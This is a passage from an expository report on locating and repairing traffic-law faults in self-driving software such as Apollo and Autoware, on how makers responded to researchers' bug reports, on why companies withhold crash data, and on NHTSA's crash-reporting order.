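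The tool assumes that only one module is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this by noting that Waymo's cars drive up to 18,000 miles between interventions, so two independent faults should hardly ever coincide. But faults need not be independent, which weakens the argument. In the Uber crash, one module's error led to another's, and an engineer might reasonably want to repair both.

A maker that knows which module failed still has a lot of code to search. In one of the PlanFuzz cases, the car stopped for two obstacles that were entirely outside its lane. Wan and colleagues compared the lines of code that ran during the faulty planning step with those that ran in a very similar scenario without a violation. Of about 400,000 lines, only 53 ran only in the faulty step. They included the check on whether the car had room to pass, which used a fixed safety margin instead of one that adapted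 to the situation. This comparison requires a near-identical run without a violation. Search programs produce many such runs while looking for a violation, and a publisher could easily include one.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool for Apollo 9.0 that uses language models to trace a fault from the recording to the code. It first identifies the faulty module, then compares each part's intended behavior in the design documents with what the code does. In one example, a car would not overtake a nearly stationary vehicle. The planner's behavior was sensible because the prediction module had indicated that the other vehicle might get in the way. The fault was in a filter in the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code. The filter discarded too many of the other vehicle's possible paths, and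 the repair added one condition to an *if* statement.

HINT ranked the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related functions) among its top five suspects for seven of nine real bugs, and first for four. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, had the right class in its top five for five bugs. Zheng and colleagues had only nine real bugs because reproducible public ones are rare, as Wan's group had found two years earlier. When they removed the step that turns the recording into a map view and a description of the scene, and left only the numbers, HINT found the right module in three cases instead of eight. A publisher can supply the recording and the scenario, but the maker has to supply the design documents and the code.

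### How engineers usually repair such faults

Chen and colleagues classified 1,331 repairs to two systems, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. The largest group, 22.9% of the repair patterns, changed how the software plans its path and speed, such as when changing lanes or avoiding obstacles. Another 13.6% corrected how data passes between parts of the program, and 7.3% changed configuration or environment settings. Path planning accounted for 27.3% in Autoware but only 9.2% in Apollo, where the largest group, at 12.4%, dealt with how modules work together.

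Many of the changes were small. Engineers changed a function's return value in 187 places, updated system settings in 177, and added or changed a logical condition in 270. The most common driving-specific changes concerned obstacle avoidance (98), stopping and parking (88) and speed (76). The study covers only repairs within a single file, which favours small ones. It also includes repairs to displays and manuals, so its percentages do not describe traffic violations alone.

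Some faults are in a trained model rather than in a line of code. If the model fails to recognise a stop arm at dusk, the engineers have to change the model itself. Wan and colleagues suggest retraining it with the input that caused the violation and the correct answer. Shaw and colleagues describe methods that adjust the neurons behind a wrong output without retraining the whole network. Driving systems that consist entirely of trained models, without separate modules, are even harder to fix. HINT and the what-if method both depend on examining modules separately, so they would have nothing to compare in such a system.

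### FixDrive

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) automates the repair. It comes from the group behind LawBreaker and uses LawBreaker's formulas for Chinese traffic law. It gives Apollo's planner new instructions for certain situations and leaves Apollo's code unchanged.

The maker first finds two moments in the recording. The violation moment is the first time step at which the car's margin under the rule reaches zero. The near-miss moment is the first at which the margin falls to a chosen threshold. Suppose the limit is 60 km/h and the car gains 1 km/h at each time step from a standstill. With a threshold of 5 km/h, the near miss comes at step 55 and the violation at step 60. The near-miss picture is meant to show the model how the trouble began, while the car could still have avoided it.

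FixDrive then sends pictures of both moments to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that can read images. It prompts the model to suppose that it is a driver, and provides the weather, the rule, the time between the pictures and Apollo's current settings. The model replies in μDrive, a small language for driving rules. A typical rule sets a following distance of 10 metres and a yielding distance of 15 metres when a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. FixDrive applies the model's rules to Apollo 9.0 and replays the scenario in Apollo's simulator.

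Sun and colleagues tried this on eight scenarios that Apollo nearly always failed. They asked for 20 repairs for each scenario and counted a repair as successful only if the car then committed no violation. They repeated the experiment with written descriptions of the two moments instead of the pictures.

| What Apollo did wrong | Successful repairs, with pictures | Successful repairs, text only |
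| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to give way to traffic going straight, on a green light | 30% | 5% |
| Turned left at a stop sign into the path of oncoming traffic | 50% | 0% |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 45% | 5% |
| Entered a junction on red | 100% | 15% |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane instead of changing lanes | 20% | 0% |
| Drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain | 100% | 100% |
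| Broke the rule for approaching a jammed junction | 50% | 20% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 15% | 0% |

The best repair for each of the eight scenarios worked every time. REDriver, an earlier tool that corrects the planned path while the car is moving, never prevented the violation in four of them. These figures come from an old language model, and newer ones might do better.

The price of $0.08 per violation covers one query. In the hardest scenario, a maker would need about seven queries on average to get one working repair, which would cost about 50 cents. The analysis takes less than 15 minutes, not including the simulator runs that check each suggestion or the labour of building μDrive into the driving software. Even so, a maker could afford to try this on every case it receives.

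FixDrive can prevent a crash without repairing the fault that caused it. In the first scenario, Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would not cross its path. The new rules prevent the crash by making the car keep larger distances, but they don't correct the prediction. They also change where the car stops at red lights, which has no obvious connection with the crash.

### Repairing the case but not the class

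A maker can complete all six steps and still fix only the published case. Suppose the case shows a car hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. An engineer could make the software slow down near parked vans. The software would then handle the published case, but the car would still hit a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a hedge. Publication may encourage such narrow fixes, since everyone will check the published case first. The school-bus violations that continued after Waymo's remedy could be an example, although nobody outside the company can tell whether the fix was too narrow or there was a second fault.

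Software engineers know this problem well from programs that write repairs automatically. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) calls the difference between plausible and correct repairs a long-standing challenge, and treats passing the final tests as incomplete evidence that a repair is correct. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists repairs that fit only the tests, repairs that break something else, and repairs that hide the symptom. FixDrive's larger distances are arguably repairs of the last kind.

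A rerun can also pass by accident. In Wan and colleagues' scenarios, the other road users follow a fixed timetable. If a repair makes the car reach the junction two seconds earlier, the vehicle it used to hit may not be there yet. The case then passes although the car never faced the difficult situation, and it could keep passing for years as a regression test.

The usual safeguard is to test the repair on many variants of the case, including some that the engineers have not seen. The publisher could release a scenario with ranges in place of single values. For example, a pedestrian might start between 10 and 30 metres ahead and walk at 1 to 2 metres per second. The publisher or a regulator would hold back some of the variants until the maker announced a repair. This would withhold little safety information, because the maker would already have the case and the ranges and would lack only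 the exact values in the final test. Each new repair would need new variants, because they stop being a useful test once the maker has seen them.

The test must also include situations that the old software handled well. *ADReFT* (2025), which repairs driving decisions while the car is moving, reports both the share of violations that the repair removes and the share of previously successful runs in which it causes a new violation. The second figure can easily matter more. Suppose a car meets a situation 100,000 times and commits a violation in 100 of them. A repair that removes 90 of those violations but causes new ones in 1% of the good runs adds about 1,000.

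Sun and colleagues checked whether their repairs harmed ordinary driving. They loaded all 22 repair programs into Apollo and ran it through 269 standard scenarios on three maps. Apollo had completed 244 of them without the repairs, and with them it completed the same 244 and nine more. Accidents fell from nine to eight, and in all eight another road user hit the car. Apollo's average speed rose on all three maps, so the repairs did not make it drive more timidly. This is good evidence that they did little harm in ordinary traffic, at least in terms of crashes and unfinished journeys. The published comparison does not cover how often the car broke traffic laws in those scenarios.

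It does not answer the objection about single cases, however. The standard scenarios are everyday city driving, not variations on the eight failures, and Sun and colleagues tested each repair on the same scenario that had produced it. They also used those eight scenarios to choose the near-miss threshold. They tried seven values, and only a threshold of 15 led to a working repair in all eight scenarios, so the method may fit these cases better than new ones. Testing the repairs on variations would be fairly easy, because the repair programs are public. Anyone with Apollo 9.0 could move the other vehicle back ten metres, change its speed and see whether the car still gives way.

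## What have makers done with the cases researchers sent them?

The makers of open-source driving software have answered some researchers within days and repaired a few faults within weeks. But nobody has published a confirmation or a repair for most of the faults that researchers say they reported. The best-documented exchange began in March 2018, when Baidu received a report that its Apollo software could fail to detect obstacles on the road.

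### Obstacles that disappeared

Zhou and Sun, two software-testing researchers, wanted to know whether Apollo could misread lidar data badly enough to miss a person in front of the car. Nobody can check by hand whether software has interpreted a hundred thousand laser points correctly, so they used a metamorphic relation, the kind of before-and-after comparison that Han and Zhou later used to filter out false alarms.

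The relation follows from Baidu's own description of the software. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, a filter uses a detailed map to find the drivable area, meaning road surfaces and junctions, and removes background objects outside it. A few extra laser points outside that area should therefore not make an obstacle inside it vanish. Let *O* be the set of obstacles that Apollo detects in the original data, and *O′* the set that it detects after someone has added the points. Then

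*O* ⊆ *O′*

Every obstacle in the first set must also be in the second. For example, an insect a hundred metres off to the side should not stop the software from detecting a pedestrian on the road ahead.

Zhou and Sun used a recording that Baidu's engineers had made on real roads in September 2017 and published as demonstration data. Each frame of lidar data normally held more than 100,000 points. The researchers drew 1,000 frames at random and ran Apollo's obstacle detection on each one. They then added 10 random points outside the drivable area and ran it again. They repeated this with 100 and with 1,000 added points, drawing a new random set of 1,000 frames each time, for 6,000 runs in all.

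| Points added | Pairs in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian in one frame after the researchers added only ten points, and stopped detecting three cars in another after they added 1,000, which is no more than about 1% of a frame's points. It lost obstacles in all four of its categories (cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects), and cars most often.

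The real number of broken pairs may be higher, because Zhou and Sun compared only how many obstacles Apollo detected, not which ones. If a pedestrian vanished and a non-existent car appeared, the count stayed the same and the pair passed. On the other hand, they did not run a series with no added points to see how often Apollo's results differ on identical data, so some of the 27 could be due to such variation. But it can hardly explain the rise from 27 to 335, since it should affect about the same share of frames in each random set.

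It is harder to tell from the figures how much danger the fault would cause on the road. Zhou and Sun tested the first three steps of Apollo's lidar processing, but not the radar or the later step that tracks obstacles from one frame to the next. The lidar produces roughly ten frames per second, so a pedestrian missing from one frame is missing for about a tenth of a second, and the tracker may fill the gap. So 2.7% is not the chance that a car would fail to brake for someone. Short gaps can still matter, because in the Volkswagen Passat tests described earlier, the researchers suspected that momentary losses of parked vehicles had disrupted the planner. Zhou and Sun found a fault but not a traffic violation, because they did not drive a car, even in a simulator.

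The researchers reported the error on 10 March 2018, and it became issue 3341 on Apollo's public bug tracker. The report was convenient for Baidu because the recording was its own, the rule came from its own documentation, and the test needed no simulator. Apollo's perception team replied on 19 March. It confirmed the error with the words "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the model with data augmentation, which means creating extra training examples by altering existing ones. The frames that had made Apollo fail could serve as such examples.

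The team replied in nine days, which is fast for this field. It explained how to repair the model but did not promise to do so, and Zhou and Sun do not mention a retrained model in their account.

On 18 March, between the report and the reply, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A faster response to the report could not have saved her. Uber's car carried the same type of lidar as in Baidu's recording, but it ran Uber's own software, which Zhou and Sun had no access to and which a repair to Apollo would not have changed. The failures also seem to have been different. Wan and colleagues write that Uber's software detected Herzberg but misclassified her, whereas obstacles vanished altogether from Apollo's detections.

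Later tests found a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) covers five lidar detection models, including one from Apollo, and reports that removing just two points can noticeably reduce detection performance. Zhou and Sun had added points instead of removing them, so this result does not show whether Baidu repaired the fault from 2018. It does raise the possibility that a model retrained to cope with stray extra points would still be fragile when points are missing.

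### Two repairs within a month

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for faults without running the software. They used CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns that often lead to security problems, on several versions of Autoware, Apollo and Microsoft's simulator AirSim. The most common weakness, at 59.6% of the total, was integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space the program reserved for it.

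The researchers checked the results by hand and picked frequent weaknesses they were most confident were real. They reported two to Autoware and four to Apollo, but none to AirSim, whose team had not responded to developers for more than six months. Autoware's developers acknowledged both weaknesses and fixed them within the first month.

Both bugs were overflows, in which a number too large for the program to store starts again from zero. In the example that Cheng and colleagues print, Autoware checks whether a rectangle fits inside an image by adding the rectangle's width to the position of its left edge and comparing the sum with the image's width. Suppose the program stores these values as 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. If the left edge is at 4,294,967,000 and the rectangle is 1,000 wide, the sum comes out as 704, and the rectangle passes the check although it lies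 far outside the image. The same mistake once caused a security hole in the reference version of SHA-3, a standard cryptographic function.

The simplest explanation for the prompt response is that this fault was easy to repair, though Cheng and colleagues treat it as a sign that the developers took the fault seriously. Programmers have long known the mistake and its remedy, and nobody had to argue about how a car should have driven. An ordinary camera would not produce numbers that large, so the repair probably made little difference to everyday driving. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that thorough documentation helped, because their report explained the related security flaw in detail. That is plausible, but two faults in one project are too few to separate the effect of good documentation from that of an easy repair.

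The researchers do not say what became of the four Apollo reports. The examples they print from Apollo's code look about as easy to repair as the Autoware overflow. One passage builds a directory-deletion command from text that a user might be able to manipulate, so an attacker could insert a command of their own. Another subtracts one unsigned number (one that cannot be negative) from another and checks whether the result is at least zero. The check always succeeds, even when the number being subtracted is larger and the result wraps around to a very large value. If Baidu left such faults alone, the difficulty of repairing them was probably not the reason. It may equally have repaired them without telling the researchers.

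### Faults in how the car drives

Developers seem to find it harder to respond to faults that show up only when the car is moving. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a search for bad driving by two systems in the CARLA simulator, Autoware and Behavior Agent, the second of which CARLA's developers wrote. The researchers traced the bad driving to 34 faults, one already known, and reported the other 33 to the developers: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA itself. At publication, developers had confirmed eight of the Autoware faults and two of the CARLA faults. All 13 in Behavior Agent were awaiting confirmation.

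The researchers had much of what a maker needs. Their tool records every message between the software's modules, so they could replay each failure. They also manually identified the component at fault and put videos online. Poor evidence alone therefore probably does not explain the missing confirmations.

The Autoware developers confirmed that the software could mistake the flat road at the bottom of a steep slope for an obstacle and stop there indefinitely. They also confirmed that it could lose track of its position under bridges, keep raising its target speed on certain roads, and carry on driving after reaching its destination. The nine faults they had not confirmed included three that matter a great deal for traffic law. Autoware detected traffic lights, stop signs and speed signs but failed to label them, so it could not act on them.

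Some of the other unconfirmed faults were missing features. Autoware's planner considered only objects in front of the car. When a reckless driver approached from the side or from behind, the lidar detected the vehicle but the car did not move out of the way. A developer could reasonably answer that they had never claimed the software could do this and that the other driver was to blame. The DriveFuzz team partly concedes the point, since it labels these cases "not implemented" rather than logic errors.

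The three CARLA faults would have been false alarms if the researchers had sent them to Autoware. In one, Autoware kept steering further left to stay on its path, but the simulator did not apply the commands properly and the car hit a building. The researchers had checked the steering commands, so they could report the problem to the right project.

DoppelTest, which Tang and colleagues later used for comparison, avoids false alarms by having Apollo drive every vehicle in the scene. When two vehicles collide, at least one copy of Apollo must be at fault. In 240 hours with Apollo 7.0, DoppelTest found 123 violations, which the researchers traced to eight types of fault. A random search with simple, unintelligent traffic produced 1,109 collisions in the same time. The researchers reviewed them and concluded that the other road user was solely responsible for every one. If they had sent those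 collisions to Baidu, an engineer could have spent weeks on them without finding anything to fix.

In one of the DoppelTest cases, an Apollo car tries to stop for a yellow light and ends up on the stop line. When the light turns red, Apollo ignores it because the front of the car is already past the line, and the car completes its left turn. Traffic law does not specify where a car may be while the light is yellow, so the researchers asked a police officer, who confirmed that a driver would get a ticket for this. Asking took little effort and removed an obvious reason for Baidu to dispute the case.

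The researchers themselves wrote a repair for one of the eight types, and Baidu accepted it into the next version of Apollo. This is the only exchange collected here in which a driving fault found by researchers demonstrably led to repaired code. Nobody outside Waymo could have done the same for its closed code. Even with open code, some faults are harder to repair from outside. In another DoppelTest case, a car moves into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle and causes a collision. Apollo has a setting that forbids crossing the yellow line, but a car that never crosses it may be stuck behind a parked lorry for hours. Baidu would have to decide how cautiously the car should pass.

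In LawBreaker, Sun and colleagues wrote that the illegal behaviours they had found in Baidu's Apollo, which broke 14 traffic laws, "should be investigated and corrected". They published their code and videos, but don't mention reporting the violations to Baidu or receiving a reply.

Their later work on FixDrive offers a rough test of whether publication was enough. It used Apollo 9.0, which Cheng and colleagues date to December 2023, 14 months after the LawBreaker researchers presented their results at a conference. Apollo 9.0 still committed several kinds of violation that LawBreaker had found in versions 5.0 and 6.0, such as entering junctions on red and driving too fast in fog or rain. The code had changed a lot in between, so different faults may be causing the violations.

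### The reports side by side

The table gives the date of the report if the researchers state it, and otherwise the year they published. "Unconfirmed" means that the researchers do not report a confirmation. The maker may still have responded, since the DriveFuzz team says it talked to the developers about all the faults it found.

| Report | Date | Recipient | Reported | Confirmed | Unconfirmed | Repaired in the public code |
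| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and Sun | March 2018 | Apollo | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not stated |
| Han and Zhou | 2020 | Apollo | Some failures | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| *DriveFuzz* | 2022 | Autoware | 17 | 8 | 9 | Not stated |
| *DriveFuzz* | 2022 | Behavior Agent | 13 | 0 | 13 | Not stated |
| *DriveFuzz* | 2022 | CARLA | 3 | 2 | 1 | Not stated |
| LawBreaker | 2022 | None mentioned | – | – | – | – |
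| DoppelTest | 2023 | Apollo | 1, with a repair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2024 | Autoware | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2025 | Apollo | 4 | Not stated | 4 | Not stated |

Excluding Han and Zhou, who give no number, the studies reported 41 faults, of which 14 were confirmed and three repaired. Two of the repairs fixed the overflows in Autoware, and the DoppelTest researchers wrote the third. These totals are only a rough guide because a single study supplies 33 of the 41 faults, and the faults range from a careless comparison to a planner that ignores traffic from the side.

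The gap between 14 and three is partly due to what researchers record. A confirmation means that a developer agrees the software can behave this way, while a repair means that someone has changed the software so that it no longer does. Researchers usually report confirmations and then publish. DriveFuzz, for example, has a column in its list of faults for the developers' confirmation but none for a repair. Some of the ten faults that developers confirmed may well have disappeared since, and others may still be on a list of known problems, as happens in most large software projects.

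### Why the true rate may be lower

Researchers have good reason to mention when a maker confirms a fault, because confirmation is the best available evidence that a tool finds real faults, and reviewers like to see it. They can easily leave out a maker's silence, which is awkward to report and proves nothing about the tool.

If 20 teams each report one fault and makers confirm five of them, the confirmation rate is 25%. But if all five of those teams mention the confirmation in their papers, and only three of the other 15 mention that they heard nothing, a reader who collects the papers will find five confirmations among eight outcomes, or 63%.

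In their static-analysis study, Cheng and colleagues sum up the outcome as "an active response from the development community". Their results include only Autoware's response, although two thirds of their reports went to Apollo. They did nothing improper, since they state how many reports went to each project. But someone who read only the summary would probably assume that both projects had replied.

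Researchers also choose what to send. Cheng and colleagues sent the weaknesses they were surest about, and the DoppelTest team sent a finished repair. Both choices make sense when developers are busy, but they raise the success rate above what an average violation case would achieve. Researchers don't write to projects that have stopped answering, such as AirSim, so those projects aren't counted.

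A paper records only the responses makers had given by the time the researchers finished it, so a maker that needs a year to retrain a model will look unresponsive. The developers of Behavior Agent could have answered all 13 of its unconfirmed faults the following month. The number of repairs is therefore less reliable than the number of confirmations.

The DriveFuzz figures are probably the least distorted, because the paper lists every fault the researchers reported and marks which ones the developers had confirmed. They had confirmed ten of the 33, or 30%. The rate for the whole table is close to that, at 34%, but only because DriveFuzz makes up most of the table. The other studies together have four confirmations for eight reports. Such small numbers prove little, though a higher rate in the other studies is what one would expect if researchers tend to leave out reports that got no reply.

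### From the public code to a car with passengers

A repair to the public version of Apollo makes robotaxi passengers in Wuhan safer only if their cars run the affected code and receive the repair, and there is little evidence that they do.

Researchers' descriptions of Apollo make it likely that its public code and the robotaxis' software have a common origin. Zhou and Sun describe Apollo as the onboard software of Baidu's self-driving vehicles, and add that Baidu told outsiders they could build their own cars with it. Cheng and colleagues write that Apollo has been used in real-world deployments, and the DoppelTest researchers call it production-grade. But none of the studies matches a particular public release to the software in a particular robotaxi.

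There are also signs that Baidu's robotaxis used different software from the public Apollo versions. In 2022, Sun and colleagues bypassed the unfinished perception part of the public versions. A robotaxi has to find pedestrians with its own sensors, so Baidu must have had more complete perception software for its passenger service, unless the problem lay only in connecting the public version to the simulator. That is possible, because Zhou and Sun had run Apollo's lidar detection on a real recording four years earlier.

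Baidu published versions 5.0 to 9.0 of Apollo between June 2019 and December 2023, at intervals of 12 to 15 months, according to the dates Cheng and colleagues list. Waymo says it introduced the school-bus fault and removed it from its whole fleet in less than three months. If Baidu updates its robotaxis nearly that fast, the public code is at best an occasional snapshot of the software they run. Baidu might then have fixed a fault in its fleet long before the fix appeared in public, and it might also fix the public version without changing the fleet's software.

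Autoware's connection to real roads is less direct but easier to see. According to *DriveFuzz*, Autoware has been qualified to run driverless vehicles on public roads in Japan since 2017, and carmakers such as BMW have adopted it. But the DoppelTest researchers classed it as research-grade after speaking with the Autoware Foundation's vice chair. Both descriptions can be true, because a company may start from the public code and do a lot of work on it before using it to carry passengers. In that case, a fix to the public code reaches the company's vehicles only if the company notices it and copies it into its own version.

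Baidu could clear up much of the uncertainty about Apollo without publishing any more code. When its developers confirm a fault on the public bug tracker, they could add a sentence saying whether the robotaxis have the same fault, as the perception team could have done in its reply to Zhou and Sun. They could later report when the robotaxis received the repair.

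## Why do companies keep their own cases private, and what must they report?

Self-driving car companies have the best violation cases, because their cars record both what the sensors picked up and what the software did with it. They rarely share these records, mainly because they fear the data would show competitors how they build their software. US federal rules require them to report many crashes, but not violations that involve no crash. For example, the rules don't require a company to report that its robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus if no crash resulted.

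### Twelve interviews

In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations about data from crashes and near-crashes. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, because companies guard their intellectual property and open recruitment proved difficult. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology. The paper describes them all as company employees, although it lists one as a university professor. In video interviews of 50 to 90 minutes, the researchers asked how people worked with the data, what they thought about sharing it, and what they would like to change, then sorted the answers into themes.

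The interviewees all agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". But the interviewees saw two serious barriers.

The data reveal how a company works. Which events it saves shows what it considers dangerous. One interviewee's team, for example, searched its data for people lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists usually end up there after a serious collision. The format and labels give clues to the design of the machine-learning models, and the recordings may come from unannounced sensors or prototypes. A collection of failures also shows where the software is weak and how the engineers are trying to improve it.

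The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as something their companies had paid for and could use to compete. Raw recordings come unlabelled, so someone has to find the few seconds that show a critical incident in an enormous amount of data. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling data. Another interviewee said "the data is the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is also the first to sell it.

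The belief in a unique advantage was so common that it can't be right in every case. One interviewee said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage". Nobody reported using outside crash or near-crash data to design vehicles. That might suggest that such data are less useful to competitors than the owners think, but it could also be because so little is available, as companies mostly publish data on everyday driving.

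Twelve interviews can't show how common these views are. Sandhaus and colleagues warn that people who agreed to talk may be more open than their coworkers, and that the study reflects a Western viewpoint, so it provides little evidence about Baidu. Most of the interviewees were engineers and researchers, who may not know what their company's lawyers worry about.

### How much a violation case gives away

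The first barrier applies much more to a sensor log than to a violation case. A log of the Atlanta school-bus violation would contain Waymo's lidar data, the objects its software detected and the paths it predicted for them. A competitor could learn a lot from that. A scenario file needs only the street, the bus with its stop arms out, the children and the approaching car, so it contains nothing about how Waymo's software works.

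A scenario file still reveals that Waymo's car failed there, and the interviewees wanted to keep failures secret. The public had already seen this failure on television, so the file would have added little embarrassment. The objection is more serious for violations that only the company has seen, because a company that publishes them will look worse than one that keeps quiet, even if its cars drive more safely.

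The cost of finding hazards gives companies a good reason to keep their cases private. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million finding the same 50 rare hazards. If one company found and shared them, the industry could save up to $9 million. But if every company expects to learn about the hazards for free, each has a reason to wait for another to look, and fewer may be found. A sharing scheme therefore has to reward contributors, either with money or by giving only them access to other companies' cases. Sandhaus and colleagues recommend incentives that offset the cost of preparing the data.

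Companies also have reason to worry about liability. The interviewees said that owning more data gave a company more responsibility for making its cars safe. They also said that many rare events involve illegal acts by human drivers, such as using a phone. Those drivers might refuse to let a company collect their data if it could end up in court. A company may also fear that its own record of an earlier violation will help someone sue it after a crash. Aviation has reduced this problem with reporting systems that do not punish people for reporting. These systems work less well if the reports are public, including to the other side's lawyers.

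Most of the interviewees were relaxed about privacy. Their companies already blurred faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may be an "excuse" for not sharing. That conclusion is too strong for sensor logs, because someone's build and way of walking, together with a time and place, can identify them even when their face is blurred. The twelve interviewees also did not include the people in the recordings. The conclusion is more convincing for scenario files, because the simulator can replace a real child with a generic figure of the same height and speed.

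### Does the public have a claim to the data?

In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue that companies owe some of their data to the communities whose streets they use for testing. They compare road tests to medical research. People who meet a test car take part in an experiment that might hurt them, without being asked for their consent.

Their argument uses three principles from the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics:

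- Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. A company can't ask every pedestrian, so the public authorities have to agree on their behalf, and they can do that properly only if they have the data.
- Beneficence means keeping harm to a minimum. If one company has discovered a dangerous situation and keeps it secret, other companies' cars may have to discover it again on public roads.
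- Justice requires a fair division of risks and benefits. During testing the public bears the risk, while the companies gain most of the knowledge.

The comparison with medical research has limits because, as Goedicke and colleagues acknowledge, the US rules on research with human subjects do not legally bind most of these companies. There is still good reason to demand more from a driving company than from learner drivers, who also practise on public roads without publishing their mistakes, because a faulty software release can affect thousands of cars rather than one.

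A commercial robotaxi service is also less clearly an experiment. Goedicke and colleagues write mainly about test vehicles and say that the public bears only risk during testing. But a working taxi service benefits its passengers, and pedestrians too if its cars crash less often than human drivers. The argument applies best just after a company changes its software or enters a new city, when nobody yet knows how the cars will behave.

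Whether sharing would prevent repeated accidents depends on what the companies share. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change to its prediction software, so another maker probably wouldn't have the same fault, but it could have a different one that shows up in the same situation. Other makers would therefore gain more from a description of the situation than from an explanation of Waymo's code.

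Even if all three principles apply, they do not require companies to publish everything. An authority can give informed consent if the company sends the data to it alone. Goedicke and colleagues recommend a level of sharing between these two, which they call proportional information disclosure. A company would share basic information about ordinary driving. After a disengagement, when a safety driver takes over or the software gives up control, it would share enough for competitors to recreate the situation and test their own software. After a collision, it would share as much as possible. A trusted third party would manage the data and decide who could see what. The proposal is modelled on a US aviation programme in which a non-profit, MITRE, collects safety data and passes them on.

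This proposal has a gap for traffic violations. If a driverless car illegally passes a school bus and its software doesn't detect the mistake, the event involves neither a disengagement nor a collision. It would count as ordinary driving, for which the company shares the least information, unless someone classed it as a near-crash.

The companies could also object that the government would be taking their property. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Courts weigh the economic harm to the owner, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. Goedicke and colleagues conclude that all three favour a duty to share, because the harm would be small, the car industry has long been heavily regulated,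 and the purpose would be to prevent accidents.

Their view of the economic harm is the weakest part of their argument. They call the data peripheral because it would not include details of the algorithms, yet they want companies to hand over as much data as possible after a collision. The interviews published a year later suggest that full sensor data would reveal a lot about a company's models. A duty to share scenarios would be easier to defend in court than a duty to share logs.

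### The US crash-reporting order

The main reporting duty in the United States comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order, and only to crashes on public roads in the United States. Apollo Autonomous Driving USA is one of the named companies, but no company has to report a robotaxi crash in Wuhan to NHTSA.

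The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's car can be involved without touching anything, for example if someone claims that a robotaxi braked suddenly and made two other cars collide. The order covers a crash only if the driving system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control to a person at the last moment.

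The deadline depends on the harm and on the type of system:

| Most serious result | Automated driving system | Driver assistance system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
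| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| Violation without a crash | No report | No report |

The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash, and even an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice. A company has 45 days to report a minor crash it learns of on 1 March, but only 15 days for one it learns of on 31 March, because both go in the monthly report due on 15 April.

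Under the order, companies that fail to report on time or truthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Under the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to report a crash involving a driver assistance system if the only listed consequence is that a car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change. For automated driving systems, towing still triggers a five-day report. The AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle authorities, supports this rule in draft comments to NHTSA, pointing out that towing indicates a serious crash even when a robotaxi is empty and there is nobody to take to hospital.

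A robotaxi company usually learns quickly when one of its cars crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, explains that many cars with driver assistance record little and belong to private owners. Their makers may never hear about a crash, or may not know that the system was on. A maker whose cars send back detailed data can therefore appear to have more crashes than one whose cars send none.

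The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025. In its 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA asked to have its approval to collect the reports reinstated for three years. The agency has also planned to turn the order into a regular federal rule. The proposal might cover more types of incident and require companies to report their fleet sizes and mileage, according to the law firm Honigman's alert *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

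### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports each month as spreadsheets that anyone can download. Each report lists the company, the vehicle model, the type of road and what the car hit, and includes a written account of what happened. NHTSA removes personal information, the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, and the day of the crash, but keeps the month and year.

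Companies may claim that three fields are confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. They have to justify the claim and mark the confidential words in the narrative. NHTSA can reject the claim, but it keeps the information secret until its chief counsel decides.

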